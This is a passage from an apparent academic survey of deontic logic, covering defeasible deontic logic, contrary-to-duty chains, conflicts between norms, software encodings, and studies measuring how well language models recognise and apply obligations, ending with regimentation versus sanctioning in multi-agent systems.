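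Adding the rules in a different order can change the method's rankings, so testing whether a conclusion follows can mean checking every order, and ten rules have 3,628,800 orders. Deontic explosion also returns, because every sentence follows when two duties are directly opposed and neither rule is more specific than the other.

### Facts, rules and superiority

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL), which Guido Governatori and colleagues developed, works with rules directly and has no ranking of worlds. It extends an older system called defeasible logic. As *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out, a theory in defeasible logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, written >, that records which rules are stronger than which others. There are three types of rule:

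- A *strict rule* has no exceptions. For example, a white fence is a fence.
- A *defeasible rule* can have them. For example, someone who places an order normally has to pay.
- A *defeater* can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. For example, a premium customer's special order may block the duty to pay within seven days without creating a duty to pay later.

In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) label defeasible rules to show whether they create obligations or permissions. They leave out strict rules for simplicity. Rules in defeasible deontic logic, like norms in input/output logic, are not implications.

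A rule is *applicable* if everything in its condition has been established, and *discarded* if some part of the condition demonstrably fails. We can prove that q is obligatory if the obligation is already among the facts. Otherwise, we need an applicable rule for q, and every rule for the opposite conclusion must be either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for q.

Formally, +∂<sub>O</sub> q means "q is defeasibly provable as an obligation". Let F be the set of facts. We may write +∂<sub>O</sub> q as the next line of a proof if clause 1 holds or if clauses 2.1 to 2.3 all hold:

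| Clause | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Oq ∈ F |
| 2.1 | O(not q) ∉ F, not Oq ∉ F and P(not q) ∉ F |
| 2.2 | There is an applicable obligation rule r for q. |
| 2.3 | For every rule s for not q, either s is discarded, or there is an applicable rule t for q such that t > s. If s is a permission rule or a defeater, t must be an obligation rule. |

Rules r and t need not be the same, so different rules for q can defeat different rules against it. A matching definition for −∂<sub>O</sub> q, "q is demonstrably not provable as an obligation", reverses each clause, so a proof must establish that q is not provable. A circular rule such as "if q is obligatory, q is obligatory" can leave q neither proved nor shown to be unprovable.

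Governatori and colleagues prove that q and not q are never both provable as obligations if the facts are consistent and no rule is indirectly stronger than itself. This result resembles axiom D, but here it follows from how the logic resolves conflicts.

### Chains of substitute duties

DDL represents CTD obligations with a compensation operator, ⊗, which we can read as "or else". Suppose a contract requires a customer to pay on time, else pay interest, else face termination. We can write this as one rule:

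invoice ⇒<sub>O</sub> pay on time ⊗ pay interest ⊗ accept termination

The later duties are not alternatives that the customer may choose from the start. A duty in the chain arises only if every earlier duty is in force and the customer has broken it. If the customer receives an invoice, misses the deadline and then pays interest, the reasoning is as follows:

1. The invoice makes the rule applicable, so the customer ought to pay on time.
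2. The customer has not paid on time, so the customer ought to pay interest.
3. The customer has paid interest, so no duty to accept termination arises.

Line 1 stays in the proof, and line 2 depends on it, so a reader can see that the customer had a duty to pay on time and broke it.

The versions of DDL differ on what counts as a breach. In the 2012 version, there is a breach if the facts do not include the payment. A later version by Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Antonino Rotolo, published in the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021), requires proof that the customer did not pay. If a customer's bank transfer were missing from the supplier's records, the customer would owe interest under the 2012 version, but under the later one the supplier would first have to establish that the payment never arrived.

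### The cottage rules in DDL

We can now write the ban and the colour rule as a single chain and the seaside rule as a permission:

- **r1:** ⇒<sub>O</sub> no fence ⊗ white fence
- **r2:** by the sea ⇒<sub>P</sub> fence
- **Superiority:** r2 > r1

Rule r1 has no condition before its arrow, so it applies to every cottage. An inland owner without a fence complies with it. If there is a fence, there are three cases to consider.

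When an inland cottage has a white fence, r2 is discarded because the facts do not place the cottage by the sea. Nothing else opposes r1, so there ought to be no fence. There is a fence, so it ought to be white, and it is.

**An inland cottage with a red fence.** The same two duties follow, and the owner has broken both.

When a seaside cottage has a red fence, r2 applies and is stronger than r1, so the owner may have a fence and the ban is not in force. The chain therefore stops there, and the owner has no duty to make the fence white.

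| Cottage | Is the ban in force? | Must the fence be white? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | Yes, and the owner obeys it | No | Compliant |
| Inland, white fence | Yes, and the owner breaks it | Yes, and it is | Repaired |
| Inland, red fence | Yes, and the owner breaks it | Yes, but it is not | Violated |
| By the sea, red fence | No | No | Excepted |

DDL distinguishes an exception from a violation because the two enter a proof in different ways. An exception competes with the ban and has to defeat it. The next duty in a chain arises only when the ban is in force, so it cannot compete with it.

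The verdict on the seaside fence depends on reading the colour rule as a CTD obligation, as Prakken and Sergot intended. But its wording, "if there is a fence, it must be white", could cover every fence. To express that reading, we would take the rule out of the chain and write it separately as fence ⇒<sub>O</sub> white fence. The seaside owner would then have to repaint. DDL can express either meaning, but someone has to decide which one the regulation has.

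A similar choice arises for Ross's example of the promise and the accident. If the rule is "keep the promise ⊗ apologise" and the accident defeats the duty to keep the promise, the chain stops and you owe your friend no apology, contrary to Ross's view. Van der Torre and Tan also distinguish the two cases, since a cliff cancels the ban on fences completely, while a promise that would lead to disaster still has *prima facie* force. For promises, then, a separate rule that anyone who misses a meeting should apologise seems better than a chain.

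### Is a white fence a fence?

The formal cottage rules treat "fence" and "white fence" as unrelated sentences. If the rules included the fact that a white fence is a fence, the duty to have a white fence might imply a duty to have a fence, which would contradict the ban. This is Forrester's puzzle about gentle murder, and DDL avoids it by having no principle of inheritance.

Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss whether legal reasoning can do without inheritance, the principle that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. They consider a dispute between Goble and the philosopher John Broome about a law against camping on public streets at any time. Goble thinks inheritance must hold, because a camper could hardly plead that the law never mentioned Thursday night. Broome replies that the camper has broken the law against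 camping at any time, so we do not need a separate law about Thursdays.

Governatori and Mullins agree with Broome. Suppose another rule permits camping on Tuesdays. If the general ban strictly implied a ban on Tuesday camping, the two rules would contradict each other, although a lawyer would treat the permission as an ordinary exception. They suggest that inheritance may still operate as a defeasible rule: if X is obligatory and X implies Y, then Y is normally obligatory.

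We can test this suggestion on the inland white fence. The new rule supports a duty to have a fence, and the ban opposes it. If neither is stronger, the proof is circular. To prove the ban, we must show that the new rule is discarded, which means refuting the duty to have a white fence. But whether we can refute that duty depends on the ban itself. Making the ban stronger than the new rule removes the circularity. The owner then ought to have no fence, ought to make the existing one white, and has no duty to have a fence. This is the right answer, and unlike the version with unrelated sentences, it preserves the meaning of "white fence". However, it requires a priority that is not in the regulation.

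### Keeping the duties separate

An inland owner with a white fence ought to have no fence and ought to have a white one. If DDL allowed us to combine these duties, the owner would have a single duty to have both no fence and a white fence, an extreme form of the pragmatic oddity.

Governatori and Rotolo's answer, as described earlier, is to combine duties only when neither depends on a violation of the other. In the volume edited by Liu and colleagues, they and Colombo Tosatto turn this into a condition on the order of lines in a proof. We may derive O(p and q) if four things are true:

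1. Op appears earlier in the proof.
2. Oq appears earlier in the proof.
3. "Not q" does not appear before Op.
4. "Not p" does not appear before Oq.

In the fence example, we cannot derive the duty to have a white fence until we establish that there is a fence. The last condition is therefore not met, and the two duties stay separate.

The order of derivation matters because some duties have more than one source. Suppose you broke a promise to a friend and were also rude to them, and anyone who does either should apologise. We can derive the duty to apologise from the rudeness before we mention the broken promise, and so derive a joint duty to keep the promise and apologise. This seems right, since you would have owed an apology even if you had kept the promise.

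The condition also detects less obvious dependence. For example, breaking the promise might leave your friend stranded, and you ought to pay a stranded friend's taxi fare. No rule links the promise directly to the fare, but every proof of the duty to pay must first establish that your friend is stranded, and therefore that you broke the promise. A breach may also support a duty indirectly, by blocking a rule that would have defeated the duty. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo prove that the order of lines captures independence in the following sense. A duty is independent of a violation if we can still derive the duty after deleting the violation from the facts, along with every rule that could establish the violation.

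The solution prevents only the joint duty, so the inland owner still has two separate duties that nobody could fulfil together. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo see nothing odd in that, because what they find odd is a single obligation that is impossible to comply with. Their position is easier to accept if we read the ban as a record of what the owner has done wrong and the colour rule as advice about the existing fence. But an owner who could still take the fence down needs to know that doing so is better than painting it. The chain shows this by putting the ban first, while a list of the two duties does not.

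### Conflicts that no priority settles

If two applicable rules have opposite conclusions and neither rule is stronger, DDL derives neither conclusion. Governatori and colleagues imagine a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Unless someone ranks these rules, an ambulance has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out. Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly (or negatively) permitted.

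The result can affect other rules, because some rules might apply only to people who have a certain permission. Governatori and Mullins consider three answers for an act that one rule requires and another forbids: the act and its opposite are both permitted, neither is permitted, or the matter is undecided. They prefer the first. They reject the second because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts, so we should assume the code is consistent. They reject the third because a judge who must decide whether a further rule applies cannot leave the matter open.

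The argument about the judge shows that there has to be an answer, but a judge could also reach one by ranking the two rules. Nobody who wrote the park's rules would have wanted ambulances to be free to stay outside. In cases like this, it seems better to treat the double permission as a sign that a priority between the two rules is missing.

Explicit permissions cause less trouble because a rule permitting an act conflicts only with a rule that forbids it. It does not conflict with a rule permitting the opposite, since people may often do either. Governatori and colleagues show why exceptions need permission rules or defeaters, using a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign allows them. If we wrote the exception as an obligation stronger than the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn.

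Permissions can also form chains, using a different operator, ⊙. Nobody can violate a permission, so the next one becomes available when the logic refutes the one before it. Governatori and colleagues apply this to the US Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, normally between 750 and 30,000 dollars per work, instead of actual damages. The chain fits the Act imperfectly because the Act lets the owner choose, while the chain permits the owner to claim statutory damages only if we can show that claiming actual damages is not permitted.

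Duties can also conflict indirectly. In a case reported in 1990, a company planned to use two ships, *Super Servant 1* and *Super Servant 2*, for two contracts. *Super Servant 2* sank, and the company could then perform only one. The court held that the company had breached the other and ordered it to pay damages. Governatori and Mullins represent each contract as a chain, "perform the contract ⊗ pay damages", and conclude that both duties were in force.

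This resembles the case of the drowning twins, but here a court awarded damages for breaching the unfulfilled duty, which is better evidence than regret that the duty survived. Someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist could answer that a company accepts the risk of such losses when it signs a contract, whereas the rescuer never agreed to anything.

The park and ship cases also show a weakness in DDL. In both, someone has two duties and can fulfil only one. Yet in DDL the ambulance driver ends up with neither duty and the shipping company with both, because "enter" and "do not enter" are formal opposites and the two contracts are not. If a drafter had written the company's duties as "use *Super Servant 1* for this contract" and "do not use *Super Servant 1* for this contract", both would have disappeared.

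### Does a repaired breach count as compliance?

Governatori and colleagues describe a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days of the invoice, or else pay 5% interest, or else pay 10%. Suppose the customer pays late, refuses to pay 5% interest, and finally pays the full amount with 10%. We can write the contract as three separate rules or as one chain, and the customer has the same duties either way. Under the separate rules, the customer has broken two of them and has not complied overall. Under the chain, the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. Governatori and colleagues prefer the chain because they think the law would regard this customer as compliant.

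The objection is that this makes a breach look like compliance, as one of their own examples shows. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. The civil penalty is 2,000 penalty units, and the criminal penalty is up to two years in prison. They write the ban and the civil penalty as a chain, "no credit activity ⊗ pay 2,000 penalty units", and the licence as a permission that defeats the ban. The cottage rules have the same structure. By the standard they apply to the late customer, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty has complied with the Act. That cannot be right, because the penalty is a punishment for operating without a licence, not a fee for doing so.

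Defenders of DDL can reply that the proof still shows the breach. It derives the unlicensed lender's duty to pay the penalty only after establishing that the ban is in force and that the lender has broken it. The licensed lender's proof contains a permission instead. The logic leaves open whether to call the unlicensed lender compliant. For many contracts, the lenient verdict is also more useful. Van der Torre and Tan note that parties to electronic contracts usually want to treat a violation as a disruption to repair, not as a breach of the whole contract.

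This reply works for anyone who can see the whole proof, or at least a report that separates repaired breaches from compliance and exceptions. An auditor who receives only "compliant" or "not compliant" cannot tell the lender who paid a penalty from the one who held a licence. A drafter can prevent this confusion by using chains only where the substitute duty compensates for the loss, as interest does for a late payment, and by writing punishments as separate rules.

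## Can software and language models do this reasoning reliably?

An auditor needs a full proof to distinguish a licensed lender from one who paid a penalty, and few people would write one by hand for a long statute. Software can produce such proofs once someone has put the rules into a suitable form. Language models can answer legal questions without formal rules, or write formal rules for another program to apply.

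### Deontic logic in a general theorem prover

Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre set out a research programme called LogiKEy in 2020. It uses theorem provers that have no built-in notion of obligation, chiefly Isabelle/HOL. This is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, a language for making statements about functions and sets as well as about individual things. Users add a deontic logic by writing its semantics as ordinary definitions:

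1. A sentence is a function that takes a world and returns true or false. In the library model, "the book is back by Friday" returns true at w1 and false at w2 and w3.
2. "Not A" returns true at exactly the worlds where A returns false. The other connectives have similar definitions.
3. O(B|A) returns true if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true.
4. A sentence is valid if it returns true at every world, whatever the ranking.

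A question about duties is now a question about functions, which the prover can handle. To check that Chisholm's set is consistent, a user can use Isabelle's model finder to search for worlds and a ranking that make all four sentences true. The earlier ranking of four outcomes would be a correct answer. Switching deontic logics mostly means rewriting the third definition, so users can compare several logics on the same rules.

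However, higher-order logic is undecidable, which means no program can settle every question in it. If the prover finds no proof and the model finder finds no counterexample, the question remains open. A formal proof is also only as good as its definitions. Even with Kjos-Hanssen's Lean-checked results, for example, people still have to decide which of Carmo and Jones's conditions to change.

### Norms as constraints

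In answer set programming (ASP), the programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent collections of conclusions that each describe a possible world. ASP has two kinds of negation. If g is "he goes", then −g means that he does not go, while "not g" means only that the program cannot establish that he goes.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write a duty as a constraint that excludes any world in which the duty is unfulfilled. People do break their duties, so the constraint also has a condition that switches it off. The paper's version of Chisholm's set has four lines, in which ":-" means "if". A line that starts with ":-" excludes every world that fits the description after it.

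| Sentence | ASP code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | −g :- not g, not −g | He must go, unless something else establishes that he does not. |
| C2 | :- g, not t | Exclude worlds where he goes without telling them. |
| C3 | :- −g, not −t | Exclude worlds where he stays at home, unless he says nothing. |
| C4 | −g | He does not go. |

If neither g nor −g has any other support, the first line implies −g, but it can be used only when −g cannot be established. No stable world can contain that loop, so each one must either include g or get −g from another source, as it does here from C4.

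The solver finds no contradiction and one acceptable world, in which the man stays at home and does not tell his neighbours he is coming. The same method works for Prakken and Sergot's example of dogs and warning signs, where the conflict cannot be resolved by assigning the obligations to different times.

However, the answer consists only of −g and −t, and doesn't show that −t fulfils a duty and −g breaches one. Gupta and colleagues intend this because they think people also drop an obligation once they have violated it, but Won's firefighter is a counterexample to that claim.

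The method also treats exceptions and violations alike. In another of their examples, one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another requires it if you are served asparagus. They write the first rule as a constraint that doesn't apply when asparagus is served, in exactly the form they use for C1. But the man who stays at home has done something wrong, while someone who eats asparagus with their fingers has not.

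Two further problems appear if we change the facts. Suppose we delete C4 and let the solver assume either that the man goes or that he stays. Gupta and colleagues report two acceptable worlds, one where he goes and tells his neighbours and one where he does neither. The program does not rank the first above the second, although C1 requires him to go. Suppose instead that he stays at home but tells them he is coming. C3 has no condition that disables it, so no world is acceptable, and the output does not show what he should do after this second breach.

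A programmer could fix some of this. In a second version, Gupta and colleagues add a marker, "ignore obligation", which appears in the answer when he stays at home. Using one marker for excuses and another for breaches would preserve the distinction. ASP also has weak constraints, which a world may violate for a penalty, and the solver selects the worlds with the lowest total penalty. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* uses these constraints, which seem better suited to CTD reasoning because they can rank the worlds that remain after a breach.

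### Recording conflicts that nobody has settled

Robaldo and Pozzato argue in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* that software should explicitly represent irresolvable conflicts between obligations. In their example, there is a fire inside a building and a sandstorm outside, and one rule requires people to leave while another requires them to stay. The two duties contradict each other in SDL. As plain ASP constraints they leave no acceptable world, and in DDL neither duty follows unless someone ranks the rules.

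Robaldo and Pozzato instead build on RDF, a standard format for data on the web, to represent conflicts as ordinary data. A program can then report a conflict to the legislators, who can change the law. They also cover conflicts between a prohibition and a permission, and partial conflicts, such as one between a duty to pay in cash and a duty to pay by card.

Facts can also create conflicts between rules that are compatible in general. In one example, drivers must pay at the parking meter, and a new law bans cash payments. The meter in Sketty accepts only cash, so nobody who parks there can obey both rules. To detect this conflict, the software has to represent the means of payment separately from the act of paying, which a logic that treats "the driver pays" as a single unit cannot do.

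For someone checking a draft law, a report of the conflict is more useful than an answer that hides it. But the driver in Sketty still needs to know what to do, so someone has to specify which obligation takes priority.

### How much computation does it take?

A reasoner for defeasible logic can work forwards from the facts. When it proves a sentence, it marks that condition as met in every rule that needs it. When it refutes a sentence, it discards the rules that depend on it. A rule takes effect once all its conditions are met and no undefeated rule opposes it. The reasoner stops when it can prove or refute nothing more.

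This takes little time because the program has to process each condition only once. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, proves that the time grows in proportion to the size of the theory. His result concerns the basic logic, without obligations. Governatori and colleagues showed in their 2012 paper on permissions that the time still grows in proportion to the theory's size even with obligations, permissions and chains of substitute duties.

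Both results assume that the rules contain no variables. A rule about "any reader" has to cover every reader, and one that relates readers to books has to cover every reader-book pair. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant for large collections of rules and proves that its complexity is linear for rules without variables but exponential for arbitrary theories.

According to *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023), deciding whether a norm follows from a code is co-NP-complete for all four of Makinson and van der Torre's original input/output operations, as it is for Åqvist's system G. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is more manageable in practice, because software can translate each question into a single propositional formula of manageable size and pass it to one of the many efficient solvers for such formulas.

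That bound does not cover the constrained version, which handles Chisholm's set. The constrained version has to find a code's maximal consistent subsets before applying it, and a code with 20 norms has more than a million subsets. Horty's default theory involves a similar search through scenarios. Clever algorithms can avoid testing every candidate, but they still have to solve many problems of the kind the unconstrained version solves once.

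DDL is therefore attractive for long regulations. It is fast partly because it omits features such as the principle of inheritance, so a user may have to state that a white fence is a fence in every rule where it matters.

For most projects, though, the main bottleneck is probably encoding the law by hand rather than computing time. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day, and that the work causes burnout. Language models could remove this bottleneck if they interpreted normative language well enough.

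### Can language models recognise an obligation?

A reader must recognize a rule before applying it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether language models rely on words such as "must" and "should" to do this. They asked six models whether each of 445 everyday scenarios that involve no duty was deontic, with and without such a word in the text. No model labelled more than 4% of the scenarios as deontic when the word was absent, but the share ranged from 54% for a small Llama model to 98% for GPT-4o when it was present.

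These words also influence people, but less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding one of these words raised the average human rating of the everyday scenarios from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

One could object that "You must take an umbrella" does express an obligation, even if nobody has a duty to carry umbrellas, and that asking whether the sentence is deontic may only be asking about its wording. Park and colleagues partly answered this by also asking whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", and the effect persisted.

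The opposite error, missing a duty stated without a deontic word, may matter more for legal work. GPT-4o labelled as deontic only 6% of the scenarios that involved duties but contained no such word, although people gave these scenarios an average rating of 3.11. Contracts often impose CTD duties without saying "must", as in "late payments attract interest at 5%". A model that relies on keywords could miss the duty to pay interest.

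### Can they draw the right inferences?

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 640 short problems about obligation and permission, such as whether "you may be absent" follows from "you are not required to attend". A further 480 problems had two premises, typically a rule and a fact about a person. GPT-4o did best overall. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy from 84% to 97% on the first group and from 78% to 92% on the second.

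GPT-4o was inconsistent on two logically equivalent forms of axiom D, which the average does not show. Without examples, it accepted every instance of "what is not permitted is not obligatory" but only 57% of instances of "what is obligatory is permitted."

Some of this is due to the test's wording. One of its phrases for permission is "you can choose to", and GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", explaining that "can choose to" makes the act optional. That is a reasonable reading of the English, and under it the conclusion doesn't follow, because an obligatory act is not optional.

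A similar doubt affects the problems based on Ross's puzzle about posting or burning a letter. Ozeki and colleagues count the inference as invalid, following most people's intuitions, but SDL counts it as valid. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the inference 60% of the time, so by SDL's standard it was wrong 40% of the time. With examples it always gave the expected answer, but the examples included Ross's letter and the expected answer. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that such gains may come from pattern matching.

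The subject matter also affected the answers, although it doesn't affect whether an inference is valid. In the first group of problems, GPT-4o scored 94% without examples when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they did not. This could be a serious weakness for CTD reasoning, whose premises often describe conduct that common sense condemns. Someone who finds "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently" repellent may reject a correct inference for that reason.

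### Can they find a breach?

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known test of conditional reasoning in the 1960s. Suppose the rule is "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each of four cards describes a nurse. One side shows whether blood was spilled, and the other shows whether the nurse is wearing gloves. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". To find out whether anyone has broken the rule, you need to turn over the "blood" and "no gloves" cards.

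People usually do well on rules like this but badly on abstract ones, such as "if a card has an odd number on one side, it has a capital letter on the other". Typically, fewer than 10% choose the right cards for the abstract version.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found the same difference in nine open-weight models, using 80 problems of each kind. Every model did better on the rules about duties. The stronger reasoning models made almost no mistakes on them. Without examples, gpt-oss-120b scored 100% and Qwen3-32B scored 98.8%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 17.5%.

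The mistakes fit matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards mentioned in the rule and ignore the word "not". For the rule about gloves, this means picking "gloves" instead of "no gloves". If the rule is that the nurse must *not* wear gloves, the same habit leads to the right card. Among rules without a negated condition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could reveal a breach for 55% of those requiring something and 95% of those forbidding something. Testing it only on prohibitions would have greatly overstated its reliability.

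### Applying real rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests longer and more realistic problems. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task includes the relevant rules and the facts of a case. A model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run.

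Dou and colleagues selected a small set of hard cases from each area. For each method, the table gives the best score that any of eight general-purpose models achieved on these cases. The score for yes-or-no questions is macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two possible answers. Random guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common.

| Task | Hard cases | Measure | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
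|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | accuracy (%) | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Baggage fees | 80 | accuracy (%) | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Tax claims, true or false | 30 | macro-F1 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | macro-F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law | 78 | macro-F1 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The abstract quotes only the best results for the two weakest areas, tax owed (44.4%) and housing law (46.6). The full results are still not reassuring. Choosing the best of eight models after the fact inflates the scores, and no model led in every area. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval around 44.4% runs from about 29% to 60%.

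Models may now be able to do better than these figures indicate. The newest model in the comparison is GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and Dou and colleagues picked the cases for their difficulty.

Prolog helped greatly with baggage fees, but only when the prompt contained examples of finished programs. OpenAI's o3 scored 90.8% with these examples and 18.5% without them. For tax owed, adding such examples reduced o3's score from 44.4% to 15.2%. Someone deploying such a system would have to test which prompt works for each body of law.

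Dou and colleagues also examined the Prolog programs for cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was encoding the facts wrongly, for example by giving someone the wrong filing status. In baggage fee cases, most errors were numerical. A solver cannot correct a wrong rule or a wrong fact, because it takes both as given.

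Scores can also depend on how a test asks for answers. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study, found that stating how many premises to list raised one model's score from 0.51 to 0.66. Some apparent failures of reasoning may therefore be failures to guess what kind of answer was expected. This is a smaller problem for Prolog, where a program either produces the right answer or does not.

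### Translating law into defeasible rules

Horner and colleagues had language models translate legal text into DDL, so that a reasoner could draw the conclusions. They used Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, whose articles can be four or five pages long. One model divided the text into short passages, and another turned each passage into rules. The researchers compared eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, and tried fine-tuning and splitting the translation between two models.

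Their main example concerns when a telephone company may close a customer's complaint. It may do so if the customer consents or if the company has complied with any of three other clauses. Otherwise it must keep the complaint open. A correct translation needs four rules that permit closing the complaint and one that forbids it:

- complaint, customer consents ⇒<sub>P</sub> close the complaint
- three similar rules, one for each clause
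- complaint ⇒<sub>O</sub> do not close the complaint

The models made several kinds of error on this passage:

- One translation left out the ban.
- Another made closing the complaint obligatory when the customer consents, instead of permitted. Horner and colleagues say that later versions of the prompt prevented this.
- Others invented conditions that the code does not mention.
- One added all four exceptions to the condition of the ban. This is unnecessary in DDL, where the permissions already defeat or block the ban when they apply.

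The scoring system has six questions. The first is whether the translation covers the whole passage, and a "no" halves the score. The other five apply to each rule in order, from basic syntax to the choice of names, and a rule that fails one question also fails all the later ones. The rule that turned a permission into an obligation would pass the first two of these five and score 0.4.

A translation that contains the four permissions but omits the ban, and is otherwise perfect, scores 0.5. That seems too high, because the ban is the customer's only protection, and without it the company could close any complaint it liked. Horner and colleagues also report a stricter measure that counts only perfect translations, which is a better guide to whether a company could use the rules without a lawyer checking them. It would be better still to run the translated rules on sample complaints and compare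 the verdicts with a lawyer's.

They describe the match between the models' rules and those of experts as promising. However, their experiments cover only three subsections of one code, and the models sometimes gave different output for the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this. For now, the approach seems best suited to producing a first draft, since checking a draft is easier than writing one. The reviewer would also need to look for missing rules.

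The method is also limited because the prompt requires each rule to have exactly one conclusion, so a model cannot write a chain such as "pay on time ⊗ pay interest". It could write the duty to pay interest as a separate rule, but the proof would then no longer show that interest compensates for the late payment. The prompt's four steps also do not include ranking the rules by strength. The complaint example does not need a ranking, because an applicable permission is enough to stop us from deriving the ban, but a ranking would matter where two duties conflict.

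### Testing for breaches and conflicts

None of these evaluations of language models focuses on CTD reasoning or on conflicts between duties, though some come closer than others.

| Evaluation | Does it cover what to do after a breach? | Does it cover competing norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | No | No |
| Ozeki and colleagues | No | No |
| Abe and colleagues | No, only how to find a breach | No, each problem has one rule |
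| Dou and colleagues | Not as a separate category | Not as a separate category |
| Horner and colleagues | Not in the complaint example | Yes, a ban with exceptions |

High scores on the first three are therefore weak evidence that a model could advise someone who has already broken a rule. Some of the tax and housing cases may involve breaches or exceptions, but an overall score does not show how a model did on them.

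A more direct test could use Won's three versions of Chisholm's story, in which the man can still go, his duty has lapsed, or he has violated it. For each version, the model would have to say whether he still has a duty to go, whether he has violated it, and whether he should tell his neighbours he is coming. The right answers differ between versions, so a model that applied a single formula to all three would get at least one version wrong. The test would also need new stories with the same structure, such as one about an overdue library book, because a model trained on texts that discuss Chisholm's example might repeat the textbook answer but fail on unfamiliar cases.

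## Should a system prevent breaches or respond to them?

CTD obligations matter only where people can break the primary ones, and a designer can sometimes make that impossible. A railway station can install gates that open only for a valid ticket, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors to fine passengers without one. The gates are an example of regimentation, which means making a norm impossible to break. The inspectors are an example of regulation (or enforcement), which means leaving the norm breakable but detecting and responding to breaches.

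*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. In a 1993 passage quoted in *Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot argued that, at the right level of abstraction, law and computer systems both consist of interacting agents whose behaviour is governed by norms. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, in which several programs act under shared rules, took up the idea. Different people may have written the programs, so the system's designer often cannot change how the programs make decisions.

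Noriega and colleagues regard regulation as the more fundamental notion. They argue that a constraint an agent could not violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm. They may be right about the word "norm", but a railway that wants passengers to pay still has to choose between gates and inspectors. Bench-Capon writes in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that, in practice, agent-based techniques often rely heavily on software that prevents violations.

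### Deleting transitions or keeping them

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines both options on a transition system, M. M consists of a set of states, the transitions that agents' actions can bring about, an initial state, and a record of which sentences are true in each state. A path is a sequence of states in which a transition links each state to the next.

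A norm, n, has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and possibly a sanction. Viol(M, n) is the set of paths through M that violate n. Regimentation makes these paths inaccessible. Sanctioning leaves them open but attaches a penalty to them. For the station, the difference is as follows:

| Transition | Possible with inspectors? | Possible with a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger without a ticket buys one. | Yes | Yes |
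| A passenger with a ticket enters the platform. | Yes | Yes |
| A passenger without a ticket enters the platform. | Yes, as a violation | No |
| An inspector fines a passenger on the platform. | Yes | Never needed |

Deleting a transition removes every path that uses it, which may be more than the designer intended. If the railway only wants everyone to pay before the journey ends, a gate also stops passengers who would have bought a ticket on the train.

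For some norms, a designer cannot delete the transition that breaches them. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning library books within two weeks. If the deadline is Friday, the forbidden transition leads from Friday to Saturday with the book still out, and the library cannot remove it because it cannot stop time from passing.

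As a general test, Noriega and colleagues suggest asking whether the system itself controls the thing in question. A bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

### Sanctions as contrary-to-duty obligations

King's *Governing Governance* (2016) uses a train station example to explain how norms enforce each other. Passengers ought to have a ticket. A passenger without one ought to pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses, the guard ought to remove them from the train. Let v be "the passenger boards without a ticket", f "the passenger pays the fine" and r "the guard removes the passenger". The norms are O(not v), O(f|v) and O(r|v and not f). The last two are CTD obligations. A repair norm requiring the passenger to buy a ticket on board would also be a CTD obligation.

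Regulation therefore needs a logic that keeps the primary duty in force after a breach, and DDL's compensation chains are one way to do this. If the gate is perfect, v is false in every state the system can reach, so the fine and the guard's duty never apply.

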